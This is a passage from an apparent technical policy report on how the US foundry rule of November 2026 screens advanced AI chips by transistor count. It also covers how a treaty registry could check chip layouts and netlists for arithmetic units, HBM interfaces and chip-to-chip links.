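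John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), raised this in a letter to BIS on 6 August 2026. As far as his committee knew, TSMC and other factories had kept following the foundry rule. He worried that they might stop, or use the ambiguity as a defence if BIS later took action against them. He suggested that BIS either issue guidance or formally rescind the diffusion rule and write a separate worldwide licence requirement for factories and packaging companies.

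### The rule of November 2026

A BIS interim final rule, effective 19 November 2026, rescinded the diffusion rule and changed the presumptions for factories and packagers. According to the National Law Review, the interim rule also created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips covered by 3A090.a whose designer is neither approved nor authorized.

The rule reduces the ways to overcome the presumption only for some chip designers, though press accounts disagree on this. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security writes that it is reducing the pathways "for chip designers located in destinations which face a license requirement". The National Law Review gives the same reading in more detail. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* gives the overly broad impression that a transistor count below 30 billion and the absence of HBM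 no longer help anyone, and that every designer using a 16-nanometre or newer process needs documents from an approved designer. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the new regulatory text still contains transistor-count criteria, which would serve no purpose if nobody could use them.

On this reading, the position since 19 November is as follows.

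| Designer | What overcomes the presumption |
|---|---|
| Approved | The designer's status |
| Authorized | The designer's status, with reports to BIS |
| Neither, and located in or owned from a restricted country | Nothing, unless the designer becomes approved or authorized |
| Neither, and located and owned elsewhere | The packager's statement about transistor count and HBM |

The restricted countries are those in US Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (which include China), plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The factory has to check both where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

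For the restricted group, BIS has in effect replaced a test of the chip with a test of the customer. In its summary, BIS describes the change as a way to oversee companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. This may be sensible policy for one government trying to keep chips from another, but it would be hard to use in a treaty between them, because a registry would need a test that gives the same result for the same chip, whoever designed it.

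### Held shipments and complaints from industry

The effect on orders was quick, although the reports are mostly second-hand. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, a Reuters report based on two unnamed people, describes an instruction at TSMC to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence. Chinese designers would generally have to use 28- or 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC could previously check the computing power of certain Chinese designs itself, but affected customers can no longer rely on that check. TSMC told Reuters it would comply with the new regulations and did not comment on market rumours.

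Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC was also holding shipments for designers outside China while it reviewed their compliance, according to Tom's Hardware. The report did not say how many shipments were held or for how long. An unnamed source told Nikkei Asia that the rule affected smartphone processors, self-driving chips and consumer electronics, and that delays would hurt start-ups across Asia.

This complaint is fair for designers in the restricted countries, since a small phone processor now faces the same presumption as a large accelerator. It is weaker for designers elsewhere, who can still rely on a packager's statement. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that Israeli designers of advanced chips can't become authorized because Israel is outside the eligible countries, and expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved. 이's *美,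 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) reported concern that losing the approved-packager route would harm Samsung's contract manufacturing business and Korean packaging companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, expects the rule as a whole to have "major implications for a broad set of industries."

BIS had expected the original rule to be much less disruptive. In January 2025 it estimated that the rule would add 375 licence applications a year, because designers in Taiwan and the other eligible countries provide the vast majority of the factories' revenue. The few companies that can make such chips would do most of the reporting. A transistor limit with a list of trusted companies evidently puts little burden on the listed companies and most of it on small or new designers.

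### From die area to transistor count

The rule defines the approximated transistor count of a die in one line:

approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

The density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. The packager needs the total transistor count for the finished package. Factories don't always publish densities, so the table below uses common outside estimates for TSMC's processes. They are about 29 million transistors per square millimetre at 16 nanometres, 91 million at 7 and 138 million at 5.

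| Process | Area for 30 billion | Area for 35 billion | Area for 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 1,034 mm² | 1,207 mm² | 1,379 mm² |
| 7 nm | 330 mm² | 385 mm² | 440 mm² |
| 5 nm | 217 mm² | 254 mm² | 290 mm² |

For example, at 91 million transistors per square millimetre, a die with 30 billion transistors would have an area of 330 square millimetres, well under half that of the A100. By this estimate, no single die on the 16-nanometre process can reach the limit, because even the largest printable die would have only 25 billion transistors. A package would need at least two such dies.

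The accuracy of these areas depends on the density estimates. Some estimates for the 5-nanometre process are as high as 171 million transistors per square millimetre, which would reduce the area for 30 billion transistors from 217 to 175 square millimetres. One common industry method calculates density as a weighted average of two standard cells, 60% for a simple gate and 40% for a storage element. The rule's definition does not specify a method, so two honest factories could give different transistor counts for similar dies.

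BIS warned that the formula's result may be much higher than the true transistor count, and for accelerators it usually is. The formula gives 75 billion transistors for the A100, compared with Nvidia's published 54 billion. For the H100, a 5-nanometre-class chip, it gives 112 billion, compared with a published 80 billion. Fast circuits use larger cells, and the connections to memory and other chips take up area but contain relatively few transistors.

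The estimate can also be too low. Groq, an American company, made its first accelerator on a 14-nanometre process with a die of 725 square millimetres. At about 30 million transistors per square millimetre, the estimate would be about 22 billion, but the published figure is 26.8 billion. Much of the die is on-chip memory, whose cells pack transistors more tightly than logic does. BIS tells companies that if the estimate is below the limit, they can be confident that the die's actual count is too, but this is not quite safe for a die with a lot of memory.

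For borderline cases, the rule lets the company count transistors from the layout file with standard verification software. The software finds a transistor wherever a shape on the gate layer crosses the active silicon, and it can count the crossings in each repeated block once and multiply by the number of copies. The reviewer has to settle some counting conventions first. Engineers often draw one large transistor as several narrow ones side by side, and the software can count these as one or as many. The rule includes "passive" transistors as well as active ones, so unused or filler devices should presumably count.

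A treaty should also state that memory dies don't count towards the limit. Ordinary memory chips use one transistor per bit, so the 80 gigabytes of HBM in an H100 contain at least 640 billion transistors, eight times as many as the processor.

### Testing the screen on real chips

Apple's M1 Max, a large laptop processor from 2021, shows how the screen can raise a false alarm. It has 57 billion transistors on a 5-nanometre process and covers about 430 square millimetres. Both this count and the formula's estimate of 59 billion are far over the limit. The chip has no HBM, but it would exceed even the limit for 2029. Its graphics cores can perform 10.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which is a TPP of 333. A separate neural-network block performs 11 trillion operations per second, which adds 176 if they are counted at 16 bits. The total is about 510, less than a third of the lowest TPP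 in 3A090.

Apple is an approved designer, so the presumption doesn't affect it. An unapproved start-up that designed the same processor would have to apply for approval or a licence.

For a registry, missing an accelerator is a worse error than flagging another kind of chip. The screen would miss both Alibaba's Hanguang 800 and Groq's chip, although both exceed the main TPP threshold of 4,800. The Hanguang 800, an accelerator for running trained models, has 17 billion transistors on a 12-nanometre process and no HBM. It can perform 825 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 6,600. Groq's chip also has no HBM and can perform 750 trillion, which gives a TPP of 6,000.

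| Chip | Die area | Published transistors | TPP | 30 billion limit | Meets 3A090.a thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M1 Max | 430 mm² | 57 billion | About 510 | Flagged | No |
| Nvidia L4 | 294 mm² | 35.8 billion | 1,940 | Flagged | Yes |
| Groq's first chip | 725 mm² | 26.8 billion | 6,000 | Cleared | Yes |
| Alibaba Hanguang 800 | 709 mm² | 17 billion | 6,600 | Cleared | Yes |

The L4, a small data-centre accelerator without HBM, meets the thresholds because its performance density is 6.6. The screen catches it now, but its published transistor count would be under the 40 billion limit in 2029. BIS presumably raised the limit because ordinary chips gain transistors every year, but the higher limit also helps small accelerators pass the screen.

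BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit would be an advanced AI chip. The Groq and Alibaba designs are unusual, but more conventional ones can also pass. The H100's performance density is about 19.4. A 5-nanometre die with the same density and an area just under 217 square millimetres would have a TPP of about 4,200, which is below 4,800, but its density would still put it in 3A090.a. A 7-nanometre die with the A100's performance density and an area just under 330 square millimetres could have a TPP of almost 2,000, and it would also belong in 3A090.a. Either could include HBM and still pass. These figures are somewhat generous, because the memory connections would take up a larger share of a small die.

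A source in the Reuters report said that some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process before the November rule. Reuters could not verify how the arrangements worked. One lawful way to keep access would have been to design dies smaller than 330 square millimetres with performance below the ordinary thresholds.

### Setting the limits for a registry

Lowering the transistor limit would catch more accelerators but also many more ordinary chips. The H100 has about 198 points of TPP per billion transistors. At that rate, a chip needs 8 billion transistors to reach 1,600, the lowest TPP in 3A090. The Hanguang 800 has 388 points per billion, which would bring the limit down to about 4 billion. Apple's A17 Pro, a phone processor from 2023, has 19 billion transistors, so either limit would flag the processor in every recent high-end phone.

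Wrongly flagging many chips would be a serious drawback for BIS, because a flagged chip may need a licence. In a registry, a flag would only mean that a reviewer opens the layout, which the registry already has. The registry could therefore use a low limit of perhaps 4 billion transistors for chips without HBM, and examine every package with HBM whatever its transistor count. This would wrongly flag a great many designs, but reviewers should be able to dismiss most of them quickly.

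The process is a better reason to skip a chip, because the factory can hardly be mistaken about which one it used and old processes severely limit performance. Google's first TPU, made on a 28-nanometre process, had a TPP of 736. A registry could check only a random sample of single-die products that use such processes and have no HBM. It would still need the package drawing to confirm that each product has only one die.

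Inspectors should also calculate the area and transistor count themselves. The US rule accepts statements from factories and packaging companies that BIS has vetted, and it excludes packaging done in China. Under a treaty that included China, governments on both sides might want their own factories to report low counts, so a signed factory statement would not be enough.

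## Reading a layout for arithmetic arrays, memory and links

When the coarse screen flags a design, a reviewer opens its layout. A large die has tens of billions of transistors, too many to inspect one at a time. But most of them belong to blocks that the designer copied many times, so the reviewer can start by looking for repeated blocks.

### Sorting the die into blocks

Software can list every repeated group of shapes in a GDSII file with its area and number of copies. Multiplying the two and dividing by the die's area gives the group's share of the die. Groups can contain other groups, so the reviewer multiplies the counts at each level to get the total number of copies. For example, Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 GPU Pictured In All Its Glory* lists 8 large clusters on the full H100 die. Each has 9 smaller clusters of 2 cores, which makes 144 cores. Each core contains 4 tensor cores,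 Nvidia's name for its matrix-multiplication units, so the die has 576 tensor cores.

A designer can flatten the file, which removes the list of copied blocks, but pattern-matching software can find the copies again because they still match apart from rotations and mirror images. The logic inside a copied block is harder to separate. Engineers usually finish one processor core and copy it whole, but place-and-route software may mix the gates of neighbouring multipliers within that core. A reviewer can therefore often count the cores exactly without being able to distinguish the multipliers inside them.

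Memory is easy to tell from logic. On-chip memory stores each bit in a small cell, usually of six transistors, which repeats in both directions with hardly any gaps, while logic consists of rows of different standard cells. Factories also tend to require a marker layer over memory cells, because these cells break the normal spacing rules. The number of memory cells gives the capacity, so a memory of 24 mebibytes has about 201 million, plus a few spares.

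Most of the circuits that send signals off the die are along its edges. They contain analogue parts, such as large transistors, capacitors and sometimes coils in the upper metal layers, and they connect to groups of contacts on the surface of the die. After finding these circuits, the reviewer can add up the area of each kind of block.

The area shares vary a lot between accelerators, so no single share identifies a chip as one. The links to other chips take up 13% of Google's TPUv2. In the TPUv4i, a later Google chip for running trained models, one shared memory takes up 28% of the die, according to a floor-plan caption from Google's paper, reproduced in the blogger maxzcl's *from Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google’s TPUv4i*.

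### Systolic arrays

Google's TPUs use systolic arrays, which are grids of multiply-accumulate units that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the array in Google's first TPU. The weights enter from the top and stay in place while the inputs move in from the left, and the running sums collect in memory below the array.

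Jouppi (2025) points out in *Architectures for the AI Era* that an array of this kind needs only multipliers, adders and storage elements, and that the wires between units join where the units touch. In a layout, the array should look like a large, uniform rectangle with no memory blocks inside it and a lot of memory along its sides. Google chose the size of the first TPU's main buffer partly to match the spacing of the array. If the tiles are intact, the reviewer can count the rows and columns and multiply them to get the number of units.

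Large arrays also use their area better than small ones, because the amount of arithmetic grows with the area of the array but the traffic in and out grows only with its perimeter. Google's TPUv2 engineers found that four arrays of 128 by 128 units took about the same area as one of 256 by 256. Sixteen arrays of 64 by 64 would have needed more, because at that size the wires around the edges determined the area.

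### Tensor cores

GPUs spread their matrix arithmetic over the whole die. Each core has its own schedulers, memory, general-purpose arithmetic units and a few tensor cores, which multiply small matrices stored in that core. The reviewer sees a hundred or more identical cores, each with patches of memory and a lot of irregular logic, with the tensor cores somewhere in that logic.

Tensor cores are hard to find even in good die photographs. Nick Evanson, a hardware writer at PC Gamer, jokes about trying to spot them "in the ocean of transistors" in a picture of Nvidia's GB202 die.

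TechPowerUp (2019) reports that a Reddit user called Qesa estimated the area of Nvidia's tensor cores and ray-tracing units by comparing photographs of two dies. The TU106, from 2018, has both features, while the closely related TU116 has neither. Each pair of cores was 1.95 square millimetres larger on the TU106, and Qesa attributed 1.25 of that to the tensor cores and 0.7 to ray tracing. The tensor figure is probably too low, because the TU116 has separate 16-bit units that do part of the tensor cores' work.

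The largest die in that family, the TU102, has 36 such pairs, so its tensor cores would take up about 45 of its 754 square millimetres, or 6%. They can complete 36,864 multiply-accumulate steps on 16-bit numbers per cycle, which gives a TPP of about 2,090 at 1.77 gigahertz. A rule that selected dies with a large share of their area in matrix arithmetic would miss this one, although its TPP is well above 1,600, the lowest figure in the US thresholds.

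### Estimating the number of units from area

If the individual units aren't visible, the reviewer can still set an upper bound on their number:

N ≤ A ÷ a

A is the area that could contain multipliers, and a is the smallest plausible area for one unit. The measurement of Nvidia's Turing chips gives a rough value for a. Each pair of cores occupies 1.25 square millimetres and completes 1,024 steps per cycle, so one 16-bit unit takes up about 1,220 square micrometres on a 12-nanometre process.

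A newer process shrinks the unit. TSMC's 12-nanometre process is a version of its 16-nanometre one, and the 5-nanometre process is almost five times as dense. If the unit shrinks in proportion, it would take up about 256 square micrometres at 5 nanometres. At 1.5 gigahertz, a TPP of 1,600 requires about 33,000 of these units, which would cover only 8.5 square millimetres. A TPP of 4,800 would need about 26 square millimetres.

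These area estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and they leave out the memory that feeds the units. But they show that a reviewer can't dismiss a patch of unexplained logic just because it covers 1% or 2% of a large die. On a phone processor of about 100 square millimetres, the same patch would be much easier to notice.

The number format matters about as much as the process. Jouppi and colleagues report that 8-bit whole-number multiplication can take one-sixth of the area of standard 16-bit floating-point multiplication, and that for addition the fraction can be one-38th. Floating-point numbers have an exponent as well as their digits, which lets them cover a wide range. Multipliers for two formats of the same length can still differ in area, because the area depends on the square of the number of digits, excluding the exponent. Counting one implied digit, the standard 16-bit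 format has 11 binary digits and Google's bfloat16 has 8. The bfloat16 multiplier is therefore about half the size (8² ÷ 11² is 0.53), although both formats count as 16-bit for TPP.

The TPUv4i shows how this affects a TPP estimate. The Next Platform's *Deep Dive On Google’s Exascale TPUv4 AI Systems* (2022) gives it four arrays of 128 by 128 units at 1.05 gigahertz, on a die of 400 square millimetres. That makes 65,536 units, as many as in the first TPU. But these work on 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is 2 × 65,536 × 1.05 × 10⁹ × 16 ÷ 10¹², or about 2,200, which is three times the first TPU's. The caption that maxzcl reproduces gives the area only as less than 400 square millimetres. The layout would show the actual area. If it is less than 372 square millimetres, the performance density exceeds 5.92 and the chip falls under paragraph .a of the US entry instead of .b.

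Total die area is a much worse guide to arithmetic capacity than the area of the arithmetic blocks. Google's TPUv3 has twice as many arrays as the TPUv2 and uses the same process, but its die is only 6% larger because the engineers arranged the blocks better. Designers also keep shrinking the arithmetic units. For the TPUv4i, Google built an adder that sums four products at once and takes 40% less area than a chain of ordinary adders. A reviewer who estimated unit size from an older chip would therefore set the upper bound on the number of units too low.

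### Google's first TPU

Google began using its first TPU in 2015 and published an unusually full account of it two years later. The chip is a good test of the method because we already know what it should find, though no reviewer would now worry about a chip like this.

Jouppi and colleagues divide the die into buffers (37%), computing circuits (30%), inputs and outputs (10%) and control (2%), which leaves about a fifth unlabelled. The main buffer takes up almost a third of the die, and the matrix unit a quarter. The small share for control is a useful clue, since general-purpose processors and GPUs devote far more area to it.

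The matrix unit has 256 rows and 256 columns, so it has 65,536 units. In slides for a talk on the chip, Jouppi and colleagues multiply this by two operations and by the clock rate of 700 megahertz:

65,536 × 2 × 700 × 10⁶ = 91.75 × 10¹² operations per second

Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 734, or 736 if you round the rate to 92 trillion first. The units can also handle 16-bit numbers, but more slowly.

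| Numbers multiplied | Speed | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit by 8-bit | Full | 91.8 | 8 | 734 |
| 8-bit by 16-bit | Half | 45.9 | 16 | 734 |
| 16-bit by 16-bit | Quarter | 22.9 | 16 | 367 |

The outline of the array doesn't rule out full-speed 16-bit multiplication, so a reviewer could recognise the grid, wrongly assume that speed, and get a TPP of 1,468, twice the correct value.

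A reviewer who couldn't see the rows and columns would have to estimate the number of units from the array's area. In the published version of their paper, Jouppi and colleagues give the TPU's die area as less than 331 square millimetres, so the matrix unit covers less than 83 square millimetres, and each multiply-accumulate unit less than about 1,260 square micrometres. If the reviewer knew only the Turing figure of 1,220 square micrometres for a 16-bit unit, they would have to adjust it for the TPU's 28-nanometre process, which is roughly half as dense as Turing's 12-nanometre one. The same unit would then take up about 2,440 square micrometres. If the TPU's units were 8-bit, they might be as small as one-sixth of that. The reviewer would conclude that the array held between 34,000 and 203,000 units. The true number is within this range, but the range is too wide for anything except an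 obvious case.

Comparing the TPU with other chips of its generation is more convincing. Nvidia's K80 uses the same 28-nanometre process, and each of its dies covers 561 square millimetres and has 2,496 multiply-accumulate units for 32-bit numbers. At the clock rate Google used, each die performed 2.8 trillion operations per second, which is a TPP of about 90. The TPU had 26 times as many units and eight times the TPP on a die about 60% as large.

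The reviewer could tell what the TPU was for from the edges of its die. It has two channels of DDR3, the ordinary server memory of the time. Each channel has 64 data lines, which each carry 2,133 million bits per second, so the total bandwidth is 2 × 64 × 2.133 ÷ 8, or 34 gigabytes per second. The chip has a PCIe port for the server but no links to other TPUs. A chip like this could run trained models but would be a poor choice for training large ones.

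Jouppi and colleagues found that this memory held back four of their six test applications. They calculated that replacing it with the K80's graphics memory would triple the rate the chip achieved. The peak rate, and therefore the TPP, would stay the same. The layout would change mainly in the interfaces at the edge.

### A recent die for comparison

Chip enthusiasts photograph dies and label the blocks. Tom's Hardware's *IR Photographer Shares Die Shots of Nvidia 3000 Series GA102 Silicon* shows an infrared picture by Fritzchens Fritz with labels by another enthusiast, Locuza. Tom's Hardware's *GB202 die shot beautifully showcases Blackwell in all its glory* presents Kurnal's labels for the GB202, the die in Nvidia's 2025 RTX 5090 graphics card. The labels mark a cache in the middle of the die and 12 clusters around it, which contain 96 pairs of cores in total.

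| | Google's first TPU | Nvidia RTX 5090 (GB202) |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | Less than 331 mm² | About 750 mm² |
| Process | 28 nm | 5 nm class |
| Matrix arithmetic | One array of 256 by 256 units | Four tensor cores in each of 192 cores |
| Largest memory | Buffer beside the array | Cache in the middle |
| External memory | 128 data lines, 34 GB/s | 512 data lines, 1,792 GB/s |
| TPP of the product | 734 | About 6,700 |

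Nvidia sells the RTX 5090 with 170 of its 192 cores switched on. If all 192 ran at the same clock rate, its TPP would be about 7,600. The photograph supports the count of 192 but doesn't show which cores work.

It's also much easier to label a photograph when the manufacturer has published how many clusters and cores the chip has. A reviewer who opens an undeclared design doesn't have those counts, so these pictures make unfamiliar blocks seem easier to recognise than they are.

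Commercial analysts go further. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, has studied the processor dies in Nvidia's B200. Its *nVIDIA Blackwell GB100/GB102 Digital Floorplan Analysis* gives customers summaries of the functional blocks, a gate count and an analysis of the memory. The public summary of its *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) attributes 208 billion transistors to one die, but that is the total for the two dies in the package. A registry that made the same mistake would overstate the transistor count of each die by a factor of two.

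### HBM interfaces

HBM needs so many wires that the stacks have to be close to the processor, usually within a few millimetres. The wires run through small silicon bridges or through an interposer, a thin sheet underneath both parts. The HBM interfaces are therefore on the edges of the die that face the stacks, and the package drawing should show a stack opposite each interface in use.

An HBM interface has a dense field of contacts, tens of micrometres apart, in a pattern that repeats for each memory channel. HBM3 divides its 1,024 data lines into 16 channels of 64. Graphics memory uses far fewer lines, generally 32 per chip, and runs each one faster.

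An HBM interface doesn't take up much space. On Nvidia's GP100, one of the first GPUs with HBM2, the interfaces appear to be at the top and bottom of the die. AnandTech's *Hot Chips 2016* (2016) describes them as relatively small in the photograph, although the memory connection is 4,096 bits wide. A reviewer should therefore look at the interface's position and contacts rather than its share of the die.

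Memory bandwidth is the number of data lines times the rate of each line, divided by 8 to convert bits to bytes:

bandwidth in gigabytes per second = data lines × gigabits per second per line ÷ 8

Under the industry standards, an HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines that each carry up to 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of 819 gigabytes per second. HBM4 doubles the number of lines to 2,048 and raises the maximum rate to 8 gigabits per second, for a total of 2,048 gigabytes per second. Eight HBM3 stacks at full speed, or four HBM4 stacks, would exceed the limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second in the January 2026 US rule.

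These maximum rates are an unreliable guide to actual products, which can be faster or slower. Manufacturers have announced HBM4 stacks that run at more than 10 gigabits per second per line, while many processors run their memory below the standard's maximum.

| Product | Data lines in use | Gigabits per second per line | Gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 5,120 | 5.2 | 3,350 |
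| Nvidia H200 | 6,144 | 6.25 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8,192 | 7.8 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 512 | 28 | 1,792 |

The H100 and H200 use the same die design. According to Wccftech, it has twelve 512-bit memory controllers, enough for six HBM stacks, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Hopper H100 SXM5 Pictured* lists only 5,120 data lines for the H100, the width of five stacks. A reviewer who had seen the layout in 2022 and assumed six stacks at HBM3's full rate would have estimated a maximum bandwidth of 4,915 gigabytes per second. That would have seemed far too high for the H100, but Nvidia later released the H200 with six faster stacks, and its bandwidth was within 3% of the estimate.

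The number of memory stacks is a poor measure of computing rate. According to Readly (2024), each Blackwell die in Nvidia's B200 has four stacks, two fewer than the Hopper die in the H100, which leaves more of the die for computing.

### Links to other chips

Fast links between chips use circuits called SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser), which turn wide, slow data into a narrow, very fast stream and back. Each lane carries one stream and normally uses a pair of contacts in each direction. In a layout, the lanes appear as a row of identical analogue blocks along an edge, and some designs have visible coils for generating the clock. As with memory, the bandwidth is the number of lanes times the rate of each lane, divided by 8.

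The H100 has 18 of Nvidia's NVLink links, as shown in a die diagram in Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*. Each link has two lanes in each direction, and each lane carries 100 gigabits per second, so the total is 36 × 100 ÷ 8 = 450 gigabytes per second each way, or 900 in both directions. The B200 has the same number of links and lanes, but Lynskey gives its total as 1,800 gigabytes per second because each lane runs twice as fast. A reviewer who counted the B200's lanes and assumed the H100's rate would miss half of the bandwidth.

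Even the manufacturer's own figures for the link rate can differ. Jouppi describes the TPUv2 as having 64 SerDes at 40 gigabits per second each, a total of 2,560. Norrie and Patil (2020), who also worked on the chip at Google, give it four links at 500 gigabits per second each, a total of 2,000. The higher total may be the raw speed of the circuits and the lower one the usable rate.

A designer can also switch links off. Eight of the H100's 18 links would be enough for the H800's 400 gigabytes per second, but the layout shows all 18.

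### Telling chip links from network and PCIe ports

PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and the rest of a server, and Ethernet both use very similar analogue circuits, and some SerDes blocks can run several of these standards. The number of lanes is one clue. A PCIe port has at most 16 lanes, and in the fifth generation each carries 32 gigabits per second, so a full port provides 64 gigabytes per second each way. The H100 has one such port, and its NVLinks provide seven times as much bandwidth.

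The logic connected to the lanes is a better clue. A PCIe controller is often a licensed block that the reviewer may have seen in other designs. An Ethernet port needs logic for framing packets and correcting errors, and often large buffers. Google's link circuits connect to a small router on the die that can pass data from one neighbouring chip to another, and Jouppi says they don't use the protocol layers that Ethernet needs. But some accelerators use Ethernet for the same purpose. Intel's Gaudi 3 has 24 Ethernet ports, each running at 200 gigabits per second, mostly for connecting to other Gaudi chips. A reviewer who dismissed all Ethernet ports as ordinary networking would miss up to 600 gigabytes per second of bandwidth in each direction.

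A treaty could avoid the problem by counting every port, as the January 2026 US rule does, but that rule excludes connections inside the package, so the reviewer would still have to identify them. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes two very large dies and eight HBM stacks on one base in the B200. The connection between the dies carries 10,000 gigabytes per second, more than five times as much as all the NVLinks together. On a drawing of one die, this connection could be mistaken for another wide memory interface, but the package drawing shows that it leads to a second processor.

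### Recognising blocks automatically

A registry with thousands of designs would need software to do most of the labelling. The closest published result comes from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that a customer can rewire by loading a configuration file. *A Deep Learning-Based FPGA Function Block Detection Method with Bitstream to Image Transformation* (2020) turned these files into 18,268 images and trained YOLOv3, a general-purpose object detector, to find ten kinds of functional block. It reached a mean average precision of 98.11%. This score combines the share of blocks that the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a detection counts as correct only if its outline overlaps the true one enough. The detector could also find blocks in designs that weren't in the training set.

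The result is encouraging, but the task is easier than reading the layout of an AI accelerator. An FPGA has a fixed grid of configurable parts, so every image is made up of the same basic elements. On a custom chip, the shapes change with the process, the cell library and the place-and-route software.

Other researchers work from images of manufactured chips. *EVHA* (2022) describes a system that cleans up electron-microscope images, finds the logic cells in them, classifies each cell and compares it with a file of the intended design. The system identifies only single gates and storage elements, so a reviewer would still have to work out which thousands of gates form a multiplier.

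In their survey, Karadağ and colleagues found that most research on chip images used 28-nanometre or older processes. Only four papers covered the non-planar transistors known as FinFETs, which most current accelerators use. Software that works on one chip often fails on the next, and people still have to correct the results by hand. Karadağ's team could reproduce the key results of only 7 of the 187 papers they examined.

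Most of the trouble with images comes from dust, uneven polishing and differences between microscopes, which a registry would avoid by using layout files. Karadağ and colleagues describe how some researchers already generate artificial training images from layout files, where the correct labels are known. A registry could train its software the same way, but it would need labelled accelerator designs, which companies rarely publish.

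Some blocks may be identifiable without machine learning. Suppliers of licensed memory and link interfaces deliver the same layout to several customers, so the registry could store the layout of each known HBM interface and search new chips for an exact match. This search would miss interfaces that a company designs itself, as well as new kinds of arithmetic units. Even if every block were labeled correctly, the reviewer would need the netlist to determine which number formats the multipliers accept and how many products each one completes per cycle.

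## Counting arithmetic units in a netlist

A layout shows where a block is and how big it is. A netlist can also show what the block computes, because it gives the type of every gate and every connection between gates. A reviewer can load part of the netlist into a simulator, feed in numbers and read the answers. If 3 and 5 go in and 15 comes out, the block may be a multiplier, and mathematical methods can then prove that it is. The same analysis would show whether the units in Google's first TPU can multiply 16-bit numbers at full speed, which can't be determined from the chip's outline.

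Finding the right part to simulate is harder because a flat netlist has no meaningful labels, module boundaries or hierarchy, as Wallat, Albartus and colleagues point out in *Highway to HAL* (2019). Researchers call such a netlist a "sea of gates". Most methods for analyzing it come from security research, where analysts look for stolen designs or hidden malicious circuits. The published tests use circuits far smaller than an AI accelerator.

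### From loose gates to candidate multipliers

Analysts usually start by partitioning the netlist into regions. According to Karadağ and colleagues, many methods assume that gates within a module have more connections to one another than to gates outside it, so software can cut the netlist where connections are sparse. Analysts can also use gates' positions on the die, because place-and-route software tends to put related gates close together.

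The next step is to regroup bits into words. A 16-bit register is one object in the designer's code but 16 separate storage elements in the netlist. Storage elements probably belong to the same word if they share control signals, have similar input logic, and exchange data with the same neighbouring registers. Storage elements with unusual input logic are more likely to belong to the chip's control circuits.

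Synthesis also loses the order of the bits in a word. In a multiplier, the lowest bit of an input can affect nearly every bit of the output, while the highest bit affects only the upper ones. Software can therefore work out the order by checking which output bits depend on each input bit.

The analyst then compares each candidate block with a library of known circuits. Matching the pattern of gates is faster than comparing what the two circuits compute, but it fails if the synthesis tool has rearranged the gates. To find arithmetic units, the analyst can look for full adders, which add three bits and produce a sum bit and a carry bit. The sum is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and the carry is 1 if at least two are. A dense group of these adders, fed by AND gates that pair every bit of one number with every bit of another, is probably a multiplier.

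The main public tool for this work is HAL, short for Hardware Analyzer, from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. *HAL* (Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues, 2025) describes add-ons that recover registers from ungrouped gates, restore the order of bits and identify arithmetic. The arithmetic add-on finds candidate additions, subtractions, counters and multiplications by a constant, and checks them with a logic solver. The paper doesn't list multiplication of two variable numbers, the operation a registry most needs to find, and it gives no accuracy figures.

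This add-on came out of the work in *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, where Klix and colleagues (2023) recovered a secret signal-processing algorithm from a configurable iPhone 7 chip that Apple calls Maggie. They then generalised their techniques and tried them on six other designs. That is better evidence than a test on isolated adders, but a small configurable chip is still very different from a data-centre processor.

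### Labelling gates with a neural network

Some researchers train a graph neural network instead of using a library. This type of neural network works on objects, in this case gates, and the connections between them. Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2022) explain the method in *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security*. Each gate starts with a list of numbers that describes its type, inputs, outputs and surrounding gates. In each round, the network combines a gate's list with those of its neighbours, using weights learned from labelled examples. After two rounds, the list includes information about gates up to two connections away. A final step turns the list into a label such as "adder" or "multiplier".

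The best-known program of this kind is GNN-RE. Its developers, Alrahis and colleagues, report that it labelled more than 80% of gates correctly on data sets that mixed multipliers, adders, control circuits and other blocks. In one comparison it was 98.87% accurate, while a simpler classifier that used the same starting lists but couldn't pass information between gates was 81.43% accurate.

At 98.87% accuracy, about 11 gates in a 1,000-gate multiply-accumulate unit will have the wrong label. These errors may well be at the unit's edges, where the reviewer needs to see one unit end and the next begin. The reviewer can use the labels to find a region full of multipliers, but would still need another method to count them.

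The accuracy also depends on how closely the new circuits resemble the training examples. In *AppGNN*, Bücher, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) tested GNN-RE on approximate circuits, which give slightly wrong answers to save area or power. Neural networks tolerate small errors, so an AI chip designer could have good reason to use such circuits. GNN-RE's average accuracy was about 53% on approximate adders designed by an evolutionary algorithm, compared with 98% on exact adders. On some circuits it was zero.

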